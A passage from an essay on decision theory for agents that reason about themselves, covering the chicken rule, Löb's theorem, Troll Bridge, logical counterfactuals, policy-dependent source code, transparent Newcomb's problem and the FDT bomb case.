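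The chicken rule works by keeping the agent ignorant of its own choice. We can tell that the agent will take the $10 because we assumed that PA is sound. The agent can't prove that PA is sound, so it can't reach the conclusion this way. If it did prove that it would take the $10, it would also have proved that it would not take the $5, and the rule would make it take the $5. The agent never has such a proof to act against, unlike the boy who never eats what he expects to eat, who does act against his beliefs. Levi held that a person who is choosing should not be certain that she won't take a particular option, and the chicken rule enforces something similar.

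Benson-Tilsen was not happy with this, because the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". It is also unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own program. But the result suggests that an agent that can see every consequence of its axioms may have no better choice.

### A door that pays only if it might be opened

Benja Fallenstein devised a problem in which the chicken rule costs the agent money. Suppose, for example, that the agent can open one of two doors. The right-hand door always pays $5. The left-hand door pays $10, or nothing if PA proves that the agent won't open it. If PA is sound, any agent that opens the left-hand door gets $10, because PA can't have proved that it wouldn't.

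Suppose the agent checks high payoffs first. It checks whether PA proves that the left-hand door would pay it $10, and then whether PA proves this of the right-hand door. It repeats both checks for $5, and so on, and opens the first door that passes. This procedure has the chicken rule built in for the left-hand door. If PA proved that the agent won't open that door, PA would also prove that the agent gets $10 if it does, and the agent would open it.

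The agent opens the right-hand door and gets $5:

1. Suppose PA proves that the agent gets nothing if it opens the left-hand door, and suppose the agent opens it.
2. The agent opens that door only if PA proves that it would pay $10 or $5, since its search will otherwise end with the $5 behind the right-hand door.
3. PA has then proved two conflicting things about what the left-hand door would pay, so it also proves that the agent won't open it.
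4. By the terms of the problem, the left-hand door pays nothing.
5. So if PA proves that the agent gets nothing if it opens the left-hand door, then this conditional is true.
6. PA can prove step 5, so by Löb's theorem it proves the conditional.

When the agent supposes that it opens the left-hand door, it is in effect supposing that PA has proved it won't and that the chicken rule has made it do so anyway. The agent would then get nothing, but this situation can't arise if PA is sound. A bystander who used the same method to work out what the agent would have got from that door would reach the same answer, and so would think the agent had chosen well.

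This doesn't contradict Benson-Tilsen's theorem, because PA can't prove the true payoff of the left-hand door. An agent that could also assume PA is consistent would open that door and get the $10. But we could build a similar problem around what that agent's stronger axioms prove.

### Troll Bridge

Troll Bridge, a puzzle that Demski has set out using results by Sam Eisenstat, makes the same difficulty more vivid. A troll watches a bridge and blows it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. In the simplest version, the payoffs are:

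| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent crosses** | 10 | −10 |
| **The agent stays** | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that the agent crosses if PA proves that crossing would bring 10, and otherwise stays. It then stays, for this reason:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing brings −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. It crosses only if PA proves that crossing brings 10. PA has then proved that crossing brings both 10 and −10, so it also proves that the agent doesn't cross.
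3. But PA can follow the agent's program and prove that it does cross. So PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing brings −10.
5. So if PA proves that crossing brings −10, then crossing does bring −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing brings −10.

Staying is not obviously wrong for this agent. It acts only on proofs, and it can't prove that PA is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. But its certainty that the bridge would blow up seems wrong, because it reasons as though stepping onto the bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

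The agent is choosing whether to cross, so it needs to know what crossing would bring about. One can defend its reasoning on the grounds that someone who knew its program and saw it start to cross would be right to infer that PA was inconsistent. But that inference, like "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", is about what to conclude from a piece of news. Demski compares the agent to a chess player who sees that she could put her queen in danger and force mate in four moves. She decides against it because she thinks that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the mate. She should judge the move before she draws conclusions about what sort of player would make it.

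The mistake is harder to excuse in a version with probabilities. The agent is certain of whatever PA proves, and it follows a chicken rule for probabilities, which makes it immediately take any option it gives probability zero. Otherwise it takes the option with the higher expected payoff, and stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

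Suppose PA proves that crossing brings −10. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it would cross only because of the chicken rule, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. So if PA proves that crossing brings −10, then crossing does bring −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing brings −10, and the agent stays.

A sensible agent would weigh the risk. If it gave probability q to the bridge blowing up, it would expect

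10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q

from crossing, and would cross if q was below 0.5. Demski's agent doesn't weigh anything, because it is certain of the explosion. It would stay even if the explosion cost it only 0.000001.

The troll has something to punish only because the agent follows the chicken rule, but without the rule the spurious counterfactuals return. Some readers doubt that the argument applies to realistic agents, because such agents can prove only finitely many things and Löb's theorem may not hold for them. Demski thinks the argument needs only an agent that respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. If so, an agent could cross safely for years, then find the proof and never cross again.

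### Facts that stand in for the choice

Chris Leong has argued that the chicken rule leaves the underlying problem in place. Suppose the agent always pictures the number on a bill just before taking it, and never pictures either number at any other time. From a scan of its brain, we may be able to prove that it will picture a 5 without first proving which bill it will take. We can also prove that if it takes the $10, it will have pictured a 10 and not a 5. So if it takes the $10, it both will and won't have pictured a 5. Anything follows from this contradiction, including that it gets nothing. A reliable advance prediction of its choice could lead to the same kind of contradiction.

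Leong concludes that the chicken rule doesn't help, because nobody has proved anything about the bill itself. This conclusion doesn't hold for an agent with an oracle. The two facts about the picture together imply that the agent won't take the $10, so the oracle would report that PA can prove this, and the agent would take the $10. Leong's point does apply to an agent with limited time, which may have proved both facts without yet combining them. It also shows that the rule is incomplete, because the agent, like the woman with the dry match, has to know which facts to give up when it supposes that it acts differently, and the rule doesn't specify whether to give up the picture.

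Benson-Tilsen notes that, instead of using proofs about itself, the agent could work out what some other program would get, such as one that simply takes the $10. Nothing the agent has proved about itself contradicts the supposition that this other program takes the $10, and the method gives the right answer about the two bills. But Slepnev's kind of agent reasons about its own program because it is meant to recognise copies of itself, whose choices will match its own. If it considers a different program, it loses this connection between its choice and theirs.

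An example of Fallenstein's shows how far apart the two questions can be. Suppose that some machine fines any agent that makes the same choice as a particular program, and rewards any agent that makes a different one. If we put another program in that program's place, it can easily win the reward. But the original program would have been fined even if it had chosen differently, because it can't differ from itself. (One can also hold that if it had chosen differently, it would have been a different program.)

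### Options the agent never tries

Most agents learn what their options are worth from experience, not from proofs, but their beliefs can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a commuter's bus always takes 40 minutes and the ferry normally takes 30. She tried the ferry once, in thick fog, and it took 60. She now believes the ferry would take 60 minutes every day, so she always takes the bus and never finds out that she is wrong.

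If she had made the opposite mistake and believed that the ferry took 20 minutes, she would have taken it and soon discovered her error. So people tend to correct errors that make an option look good, but they may never correct errors that make it look bad. Even if a new timetable has slowed the ferry to 60 minutes and made her belief true, it is hard to call that belief knowledge. She would have believed the same thing if the ferry still took 30 minutes, so her belief isn't sensitive and is true only by luck.

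The usual remedy is *exploration*, in which the agent occasionally takes an option that looks worse to see what happens. Suppose the commuter takes the ferry on one morning in 20, chosen at random. If the ferry really takes 60 minutes, she loses 20 minutes each time, or one minute a day on average. If it normally takes 30, she will find this out and can save 10 minutes a day from then on.

Under the chicken rule, an agent takes an option whenever it has proved that it won't. In other versions, it takes the option whenever it gives it probability zero, or a probability below some small number. Exploration is a similar method in which the agent takes each option at random with a small probability. The chicken rule ensures that the agent can suppose without contradiction that it takes an option, while exploration gives it some experience of doing so.

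Exploration works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it might treat those occasions as special and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* builds a test around this problem, in which the agent makes an observation that lets it infer whether it will explore. If the agent ignores the observation, it can estimate the result of each option, but it loses any other information the observation contains. If it uses the observation, it may learn that it won't explore, and then some options have probability zero again.

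A commenter there calls exploration "a hack" and thinks the uncertainty an agent has before it finishes thinking should be enough. Another asks why, then, nearly every method for choosing among slot machines relies on exploration to correct estimates that are too low. The reply is that a gambler who will play many rounds has good reason to give up some winnings early on for information. Someone who will choose only once has no such reason, and for her exploration would only give the probabilities a meaning.

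Someone who explores can also learn the wrong lesson. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a person applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. If she is honest but steals rarely and at random, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may not think a single lapse worth punishing, so she profits when she steals. If she concluded that stealing is profitable and made it her policy, the interviewer would see this and not hire her. She has learned what happens when an honest person steals unexpectedly, but she needs to know what would happen if she were a thief. The hitchhiker would have a similar problem if she tried to learn whether to pay by occasionally walking away from the cash machine.

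### Knowing the rule but not the result

The commenter's idea that unfinished thinking provides enough uncertainty has a counterpart in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), which studies agents that are certain they will take the act with the highest expected payoff but don't yet know which act that is. Such an agent has neither ruled out nor concluded that it will take the $10, so it can work out what would follow if it did, without needing a chicken rule.

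They aim to show when an agent would not want to rewrite its own program, the question Benson-Tilsen left open about the chicken rule. They prove that, under several assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers an act that modifies itself. They admit that one of these assumptions is strong, because it requires the agent to estimate how good its choice will be as accurately as if it already knew what it would choose. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it. Their proof also relies on ordinary probabilities, and there is still no satisfactory account of an agent that hasn't yet worked out the consequences of its beliefs. They offer only conjectures about what such an account should look like.

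In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) instead let agents predict their own acts along with everything else. An agent's own choice is then evidence about what similar agents will choose. Suppose an agent plays an exact copy of itself in a game where each does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. The agent can expect the copy to cooperate if it cooperates itself. If the possibilities an agent considers at the start include the true one, its predictions converge on the true probabilities.

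But those are the probabilities of what actually happens, so this convergence need not correct an agent's belief about an act it never takes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does the best it can according to its own beliefs. If both copies start out convinced that the other would respond to cooperation with betrayal, each betrays the other in every round and never sees anything that contradicts its belief.

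## Observations that a different choice would have made false

A robot learns enough physics to discover that it is a robot, and reads that its program is A. It believes it can do either X or Y, and it does X. Later it runs a copy of A on everything it had observed before it acted. The copy returns X, but the robot still thinks it could have done Y. What would have happened if it had done Y?

Jessica Taylor uses this example to show why it is hard to suppose that a program acts differently than it does. Calculation determines what A returns for a given input, just as it determines the product of 7 and 8. If the robot had observed the same things and done Y, it seems that A would have returned Y, which is as impossible as 7 × 8 being 54. Taylor's robot has this problem even if it proves nothing until after it chooses, whereas the agent choosing between $5 and $10 went wrong because of what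 it could prove beforehand.

### Three answers about the robot

One could accept that the robot is asking about an impossible world, in which A returns Y. Researchers call this a *logical counterfactual*. In that world, A returns Y by supposition and X by calculation, and any statement follows from this contradiction. Anyone who gives this answer has to explain which consequences to draw and which to ignore. Taylor thinks that nobody has done this well, and that such reasoning can only go so far before it runs into the contradiction.

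Taylor used to prefer *counterfactual nonrealism*, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened. While the robot is choosing, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can consider material conditionals such as "if I do Y, I get at least $10" and pick the act with the best guaranteed result. Once it has calculated that A returns X, every conditional beginning "if I do Y" is true, so these conditionals can no longer show whether it chose well. An onlooker with a faster computer may finish the same calculation while the robot is still choosing. Whether the robot's choice is good then seems to depend on who is judging it. The onlooker knows more than the robot, but as a result can say nothing useful about Y. The robot may also come across spurious counterfactuals before it acts.

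Taylor came to favour *policy-dependent source code*. A program can follow only one policy. If the robot's policy had been to do Y on reading that its program was A, it would have had a different program, B, and would have read "B" instead. So we never have to imagine A returning Y. The robot's mistake was to imagine a different action while holding fixed what it had read.

Suppose that B does Y on reading "A" but X on reading "B". A robot running B would read "B", never "A", so it would do X. To work out what the robot would have done, we therefore need its whole policy, including what it does on reading "B".

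Taylor's answer also means giving up the common assumption that what an agent sees at a given time can depend only on what it did earlier. The robot reads its program before it acts, but what it reads varies with the policy it will act on. Plantinga similarly held that God would have had a different belief if Jones had not been going to mow his lawn. The robot's case doesn't require an infallible being, because the robot reads the same program that later makes it act.

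In return, the robot doesn't need the chicken rule. A proof that A returns X does not stop the robot from considering Y, because if the robot did Y, it would not be running A.

### Does the robot know its own program?

Someone might argue that the robot doesn't know its program is A, because it would have been wrong about this if it had done Y. The argument appeals to sensitivity, the condition that one would not hold a belief if it were false.

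In the impossible world, the robot's program is still A. The robot reads "A", correctly believes that its program is A, and does Y, so supposing that it does Y gives no reason to doubt this belief. To test the belief for sensitivity, we would have to suppose instead, for example, that the factory had installed a different program, and ask whether the robot would have noticed.

On Taylor's later view, the robot's program is not A in the world where it does Y, so the belief that its program is A would be false there. Whether the robot would still hold that belief depends on how it learned about its program. If it read the program directly from its own memory, it would have read "B", and so would not have believed that its program was A. If it relied on a factory label that would still have read "A", it would have held the false belief, so its actual belief is not sensitive.

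The views differ more about the robot's belief about what it will do. Suppose the robot runs a copy of A before it acts and concludes that it will do X. If it had done Y in the impossible world, the copy might also have returned Y, so that the robot expected Y, or the copy might still have returned X, so that the robot expected X and was wrong. It is hard to see what could settle this, because A can't return Y in either case. On Taylor's view, if the robot had done Y, it would have read "B", run a copy of B and expected Y.

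| If the robot had done Y | "My program is A" | "I will do X" |
|---|---|---|
| **A would have returned Y** | True, and the robot would have believed it | False, and it is unclear whether the robot would have believed it |
| **There is no fact of the matter** | No verdict | No verdict |
| **It would have run B and read "B"** | False, but the robot would not have believed it | False, but the robot would not have believed it |
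| **It would have run B under a label saying "A"** | False, and the robot would have believed it | False, and the robot would have believed it |

Safety is easier to apply, because it depends only on whether the robot could easily have been wrong. If the robot reads its memory with equipment that almost never fails, its belief about its program is safe whichever view is right.

### How different the world would have been

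Abram Demski doubted that policy-dependent source code removes the contradictions, because if programmers wrote A, supposing that the robot runs B conflicts with that fact. Taylor replied that under that supposition, the robot should expect to learn that the programmers wrote B and that something in their work had gone differently. This difference would trace back to a different chance event, different initial conditions or different laws of physics. Supposing B therefore means supposing a different past, but Taylor sees no contradiction in that.

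Philosophers who discuss determinism also have to decide whether the laws or the past would have been different if someone had chosen differently. As Wolfgang Schwarz notes in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, many think that either answer causes trouble for causal decision theory. Taylor is willing to accept either answer.

Demski's main objection was that the changed world might be very unlike ours. Suppose an agent has often chosen between a left path, which always pays $10, and a right path, which pays $5, and has learned to go left. To consider going right, it has to imagine a program that goes right despite everything the agent has learned. Perhaps such programs mostly exist in worlds where this kind of choice is rare and the right path usually pays $100. The agent would then go right and get $5.

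Taylor answered that logical counterfactuals are no less strange, because they require us to imagine that a program built to get the most money goes right when left is obviously better. If an agent did go right, we would more naturally conclude that it wasn't built only to get money. Demski thought that even if this is so, it misses the point, because what the right path pays in some very different world has little to do with what the agent should do in this one.

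To make the objection more precise, Demski imagined programs with a special exception. One of them goes right whenever it has had at least ten turns and has gone right on at most a tenth of them. Suppose that payoffs vary wildly among the worlds that produce such programs, and that about one in ten of these worlds is far better than ours. Then there may be a program with such an exception in a wonderful world that has looked just like ours so far. When our agent has gone left nine times out of ten, that program is about to go right. If our agent goes left, it learns that it isn't the lucky one, so it goes right too. It does the same whenever its share of right turns falls to a tenth, and so it averages about

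0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $5 = $9.50

a turn instead of $10. Demski admitted that this was speculative, since Taylor hadn't specified how such an agent decides.

Taylor replied by distinguishing the goal an agent thinks it has from the goal its behaviour serves. If an agent that is trying to get money supposes that it goes right, there are three possibilities: going right gets the most money, its behaviour serves some other goal, or its behaviour serves no goal consistently. Logical counterfactuals require the first, which Taylor thinks is the strangest. The more exceptions an agent makes, the more evidence it has that it came from a process that produces agents with complicated goals. Taylor therefore expects the theory to resemble evidential decision theory, which values an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it.

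Demski found this more plausible but still expected the problem to arise. That seems right, because Taylor explains which world we should imagine but not why its payoffs should guide a choice in ours. News that a sensible woman picked up a $1 bill suggests that she profited, but that is no reason to leave the $100 bill on the ground.

Another reader pointed out that many programs would do Y, and asked which one the robot should imagine. Taylor conceded that the view doesn't determine this. In most decision problems it makes no difference, and in others we may be able to assume a particular family of programs, but Taylor agreed that theoretical problems remain. One suggestion is to use the program most like A, except that it does Y in this case. Taylor accepted this as one version of the view, but noted that crudely inserting special cases can be "stupid", and that an agent could be punished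 for it in a problem like Troll Bridge.

The example of the robot with the factory label shows that this gap matters for knowledge. If the factory would have installed B on purpose, the label would have read "B", and the robot would not have been wrong. If B would have resulted from a fault in copying A, the label would still have read "A", and the robot would have been wrong. We therefore can't tell whether the robot would have been mistaken until we know how it would have come to run B.

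Taylor argues for the view mainly by comparing it with logical counterfactuals, which have a known contradiction at their centre. The view has no known contradiction of that kind, though nobody has worked it out.

### Does a program already settle what it would do?

Taylor and Demski also disagreed about how to describe a policy. Logicians often write an agent as a function, so that A(tails) = pay means A pays if it sees a coin land tails. Demski argued that anyone who uses this notation already assumes there are facts about what the agent would do.

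Suppose that a predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it would have paid on tails. (This problem is called *counterfactual mugging*.) The agent sees heads and is waiting to find out whether it gets the money. Demski's test for a real counterfactual fact is whether it can be true or false regardless of whether its condition is met. The statement might take any of these forms:

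- "If the coin landed tails, the agent pays", as a material conditional. This is true simply because the coin landed heads, so it fails the test.
- The probability that the agent pays, given that the coin landed tails. This is undefined once the agent is certain of heads, so it fails too.
- A(tails) = pay. This can be true or false even though the coin landed heads, so it passes.

Demski concluded that anyone who describes agents as functions accepts that there are counterfactual facts. A strict nonrealist would say only that the predictor calculates something and calls it what the agent would have done, and that there is no correct way to do this calculation.

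Taylor replied that A(tails) = pay is an ordinary logical fact. If a program sorts lists, there is a fact about what it would return for the list 3, 1, 2, 4, even if nobody ever gives it that list. We can suppose without contradiction that it receives the list, because this changes only its input. Supposing that the same program returns something else for the same input does lead to a contradiction. Taylor agreed that Demski's point holds if the observation is itself a logical fact, such as the value of a digit of π, because that digit could not have been different. Demski accepted this clarification.

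If Taylor is right, a nonrealist about the robot's question can still say that the hitchhiker is wrong to think she would pay, as long as something in her works like a program that returns "keep" for an input she never receives. No such fact answers the robot's question about what would have happened if A had returned Y.

### A full box that some agents never see

A predictor can also make what an agent sees depend on the agent's policy, even if the agent doesn't know its own program. In *Newcomb's problem*, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent may take either a large box alone or both the large box and a small box containing $1,000. The large box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor has foreseen that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise it is empty. In the original version, the agent can't see inside the large box.

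Now suppose that the large box is transparent and the predictor is never wrong. The predictor fills the large box if and only if the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. Suppose also that an agent who sees an empty large box takes both boxes.

| What the agent does if it sees a full box | What it actually sees | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes only the large box** | A full box | $1,000,000 |
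| **Takes both boxes** | An empty box | $1,000 |

If an agent's policy is to take both boxes when the large one is full, then it never is full. What could such an agent know if it were looking at a full box? It might believe three things:

1. The large box is full.
2. The predictor is never wrong.
3. I take both boxes when I see that the large one is full.

The claims that the box is full, that the agent has this policy, and that the predictor is infallible cannot all be true, though any two of them can be true together. Only true claims can be known, so the agent can know at most two of them. If the box is full and the agent has this policy, the predictor has made a mistake, so the agent does not know that the predictor is infallible, however good its record was. If the predictor is infallible and the agent has this policy, the box isn't full, whatever the agent seems to see.

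If the box is full and the predictor is infallible, the agent is wrong about its policy. It will take only the large box, and it could learn this by looking at the money. It may still be able to reach for both boxes, as the walker was able to turn right. But if it did take both, either the box was not full or the predictor was not infallible, so it would not have known both of those things.

What the agent should do is a separate question. Schwarz thinks it is rational to take both boxes when both are transparent, because this guarantees $1,000 more than taking only the large one. If the predictor is very accurate but not infallible, nearly everyone who takes only the large box leaves with $1,000,000, and most people who take both leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares, who judge a way of choosing by how well it pays, think this makes it rational to take only the large box, but Schwarz doesn't.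 If the predictor is infallible, nobody who sees that the large box is full has the chance to take both, as Schwarz advises.

### An impossible situation and a possible input

Perhaps there is no answer to what an agent with this policy would do or know in front of a full box, because the situation is impossible. Chris Leong considers this possibility in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, using the example of a hitchhiker whose driver always predicts correctly whether she will pay. If she would never pay, the driver never takes her to town. Supposing that she is in town is therefore contradictory, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction, including that she pays.

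But the driver has to predict what the traveller would do in town, and this answer leaves unclear what he is predicting. One could allow him a tiny rate of error. Suppose he draws a number from 1 to 10,000, takes every traveller if he draws 1, and otherwise predicts infallibly. If he draws 120, we can easily imagine that he had drawn 1 instead, in which case a traveller who never pays would have reached town. Leong finds this unsatisfactory, because a traveller might reasonably act differently with a driver who sometimes errs than with one who never does.

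Leong solves this by distinguishing a situation from an input that represents it. A traveller who always pays can be in town and make certain observations there. Leong feeds those observations to the decision procedure of a traveller who never pays. The output is what this second traveller "would do in town", and it is what the driver predicts. No contradiction arises, because the procedure can receive the input "you are in town" while the traveller is still in the desert. Leong later noticed that updateless decision theory already does something very similar.

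This gives the predictor something definite to predict and also helps with the question of knowledge. If we give an agent the input "the large box is full" when the box is empty, the agent may come to believe that the box is full, but it does not know this. Leong holds that questions about the impossible situation are meaningless and that only questions about the input have answers. That is a little strong, because if the input represents the situation, asking about the input is a way of asking about the situation.

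An agent that sees a full box cannot validly infer that its situation is possible just because it is in it. A program given the same input as part of someone else's prediction would make the same inference and be wrong.

### Forgetting what is in the box

Leong argues instead in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* that we have to erase some information before we have a real decision problem. If an agent knows that the box is full and that the predictor is infallible, only one choice is consistent with what it knows, so it has nothing to decide.

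Here we erase the fact that the large box is full, along with anything that implies which choice the agent will make. This leaves two consistent possibilities. Either the agent sees that the large box is full, takes only that box and gets $1,000,000, or it sees that the large box is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. So it does better as an agent that takes only the large box. We also have to ask what is best for the agent whatever it sees, instead of what is best for an agent that has already seen a full box.

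Erasure also handles the choice between $5 and $10. The agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p. Its expected payoff is then

$5p + $10(1 − p) = $10 − $5p,

which is highest when p = 0. It doesn't have to prove anything about its own program, so it can't be misled by a spurious proof.

Sometimes an agent can't safely forget so much. In another of Leong's examples, an agent that takes only the large box is then offered a choice of $1,000 or $2,000, and an agent that takes both is offered a choice of nothing or $10,000,000. If the agent forgets that it wants money, it can't tell which amount it would later choose, so it can't tell what taking both boxes is worth. Leong's solution is for the agent to choose a policy for all three decisions at once. The best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10,000,000, for a total of $10,001,000. The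 best policy that starts by taking only the large box earns $1,002,000.

In a discussion under the essay, one reader objected that agents don't need to forget anything, because they can benefit from choices that contradict what they seem to know. Suppose an infallible predictor cooks you dinner and only serves food that you will eat. It serves you a pudding you hate. You can infer that you will eat it, but you should have a policy of refusing, because then the predictor never serves it to you. The reader thought it is literally true that you would refuse the pudding, although you never get the chance.

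If a person with this policy saw the pudding, she would be in much the same position as the boy who never eats what he expects to eat. What she saw would imply that she was about to eat it, but she would not. But the boy actually sits down to breakfast and makes his belief false, whereas an infallible predictor never serves her the pudding.

Leong replied that if you are in a situation, it must be consistent, so you can make it inconsistent only in an analogical sense. Leong also asked how to tell which inconsistent acts count as options. The reader answered that a decision procedure already contains a list of the acts it considers, and that Leong had given no general rule for what to erase. This criticism is fair, because the solution to the boxes example depends mostly on the decision to forget the money and remember the predictor. Leong later came to think that talk of erasure was misleading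 here. On this later view, the agent should assume only that it either sees a full box or is being simulated as seeing one, rather than forget that it sees one. Leong thinks social convention partly determines which assumptions we may relax without changing the problem.

A decision theory can require an agent to disregard something she has observed, even if she knows it is true. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett defends a version of causal decision theory in which an agent chooses whole policies and disregards observations made at certain times. Barnett admits that this is counterintuitive, but argues that it is a virtue in an agent that has to give others reliable assurances, as the hitchhiker does. The hitchhiker may know that she is safe in town, but if she lets this affect whether she pays, a driver who is good enough at predicting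 her choice will leave her in the desert.

### The agent in the predictor's simulation

A predictor might work by running a simulation of the agent and showing it a full box. The agent in front of the box then can't be sure that it is the real one. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study this idea for a range of decision problems. (CDT is causal decision theory, and the *ex ante* optimal policy is the one an agent would have wanted to commit itself to beforehand.)

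Their opening example is the original problem, with an opaque large box. Suppose that the agent thinks it equally likely that it is real and that it is the simulation. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If it is real, taking one box loses it $1,000. So taking one box is better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500,

even though the agent counts only what its act causes. In fact, it should take one box if it gives a probability of more than 1/1,001 to being the simulation, provided that it cares as much about the real agent's money as about its own.

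*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* applies the same kind of uncertainty to the transparent box. Suppose an agent knows that its policy is to take both boxes when the large one is full, and that the predictor is infallible. If it sees a full box, it can conclude that it is the simulation and that the money isn't real, because the real agent never sees a full box. But then it has an excellent reason to take only the large box, because that would get the real agent $1,000,000. So if it follows causal decision theory, it will not keep its policy of taking both.

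If its policy is instead to take one box, both it and its simulation see a full box. It can think that the two possibilities are equally likely, and by the sum above it should take one box. It doesn't know that there is money in front of it, even if there is, because an agent in the simulation would have the same grounds for that belief and be wrong.

This reply makes sense of an observation that otherwise seems impossible, but it depends on how the predictor works. Leong points out that a predictor might reason about an agent in general terms without simulating it, and that even a simulation might reproduce only the parts of the agent's mind that affect its decisions. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway, since the prediction matches what the agent does. This suggestion is harder to accept if the prediction is only a line in a notebook.

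They also show that this use of beliefs about where one is has limits. They call a theory of such beliefs *faithful* if, roughly, it requires an agent to give some probability to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and to think that its act affects what that copy does. They call a theory *fanciful* if it ever gives some probability to being in a state that has no chance of occurring under the agent's policy. An agent with a policy of taking both boxes would have a fanciful belief if it thought that it might really be standing in front of $1,000,000. Their approaches work when the predictor's behaviour changes smoothly as the agent's policy changes. If that behaviour can change discontinuously, there is a decision problem in which no faithful theory can lead a causal decision theorist to the best policy without being fanciful.

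### A bomb in plain view

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* introduced a case in which the predictor can make mistakes. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and you will burn to death if you take that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to predict which box you would take. She put a bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted that you would take the right one, and she left a note saying she had predicted you would take the right box. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect your reputation.

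Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, tells you to choose as if you were settling what your decision procedure returns wherever anyone runs it, including in the predictor's simulation. It tells you to take the left box. If your policy is to do so even when you see a bomb, there is almost certainly no bomb, and you keep your $100. If your policy is to take the right box, you almost certainly lose $100. Before you know what is in the boxes, the policy of taking the left box has the lower expected cost unless you count your death as a loss of more than

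$100 × 10²⁴ = $10²⁶.

Here, unlike in the case of the full box with an infallible predictor, you can know that the bomb you see is there. A policy of taking the left box makes it extremely unlikely that you will ever see a bomb in it, but if you do see one, the policy doesn't make what you see false. "There is a bomb in the left box", "I take the left box when I see a bomb there" and "the predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion times" can all be true together, in which case this is one of the times when the predictor is wrong.

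It would still be hard for you to know all three. Suppose that before you saw the boxes, you thought there was one chance in a million that you would lose your nerve and take the right box. People who would take the right box almost always see a bomb, and people who would take the left box see one only once in a trillion trillion times. After you see the bomb, the probability that you will take the left box is therefore about

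10⁻²⁴ / 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

So the bomb is overwhelming evidence that you are about to take the right box. If you still know that you will take the left one, that knowledge must come from deciding to take it, not from your earlier confidence in your policy.

Critics think it absurd to take the left box when you can see the bomb. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* reports their charge that the theory violates *guaranteed payoffs*, the principle that if you know what each option will bring you, you should take the best one. You know that the right box costs $100 and the left one will kill you. The critics argue that although the predictor's accuracy made this situation unlikely, you are now in it, and burning to death won't save you $100 in any other situation.

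Defenders reply that you can't treat the prediction as independent of your choice. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* compares the agent and the predictor to a person and a calculator that both add 34 and 42. They get the same answer because they are doing the same sum, although neither causes the other's answer. Defenders conclude that we should judge a policy by how it does in all the situations it leads to, and that people who would take the left box nearly always keep their $100. Some add that your choice settles whether the predictor was right. It does, just as the walker settles at noon whether her breakfast belief was true, but it doesn't change where the bomb is.

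Defenders would have a better answer if the predictor were infallible. They could say that nobody who would take the left box ever sees a bomb there, so the policy never harms anyone. But the predictor sometimes errs, so the policy does kill people, however rarely. Defenders therefore have to say that a very small chance of a terrible death is worth accepting to save $100, and that you should carry out the policy even if you turn out to be the unlucky one. The hitchhiker's policy of paying is easier to defend, because she loses only $100 in the situation it usually leads to.

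The possibility of being the simulation does not settle the dispute, because each policy looks best to an agent that already has it. Suppose that the predictor shows her simulation a bomb, and count death as a loss of $1,000,000, as Yudkowsky and Soares did for the hitchhiker. If your policy is to take the right box, both you and the simulation see a bomb, so you are equally likely to be either. Switching to the left box would save the real agent $100 if you are the simulation but kill you if you are not, so you should keep taking the right one. If your policy is to take the left box, the simulation always sees a bomb and the real agent almost never does, so you can be nearly certain that you are the simulation. Taking the left box is then harmless, while taking the right one would put a bomb in front of the real agent. This is compatible with Cooper and colleagues' proof, which shows only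 that the best policy is among those causal decision theory can endorse.
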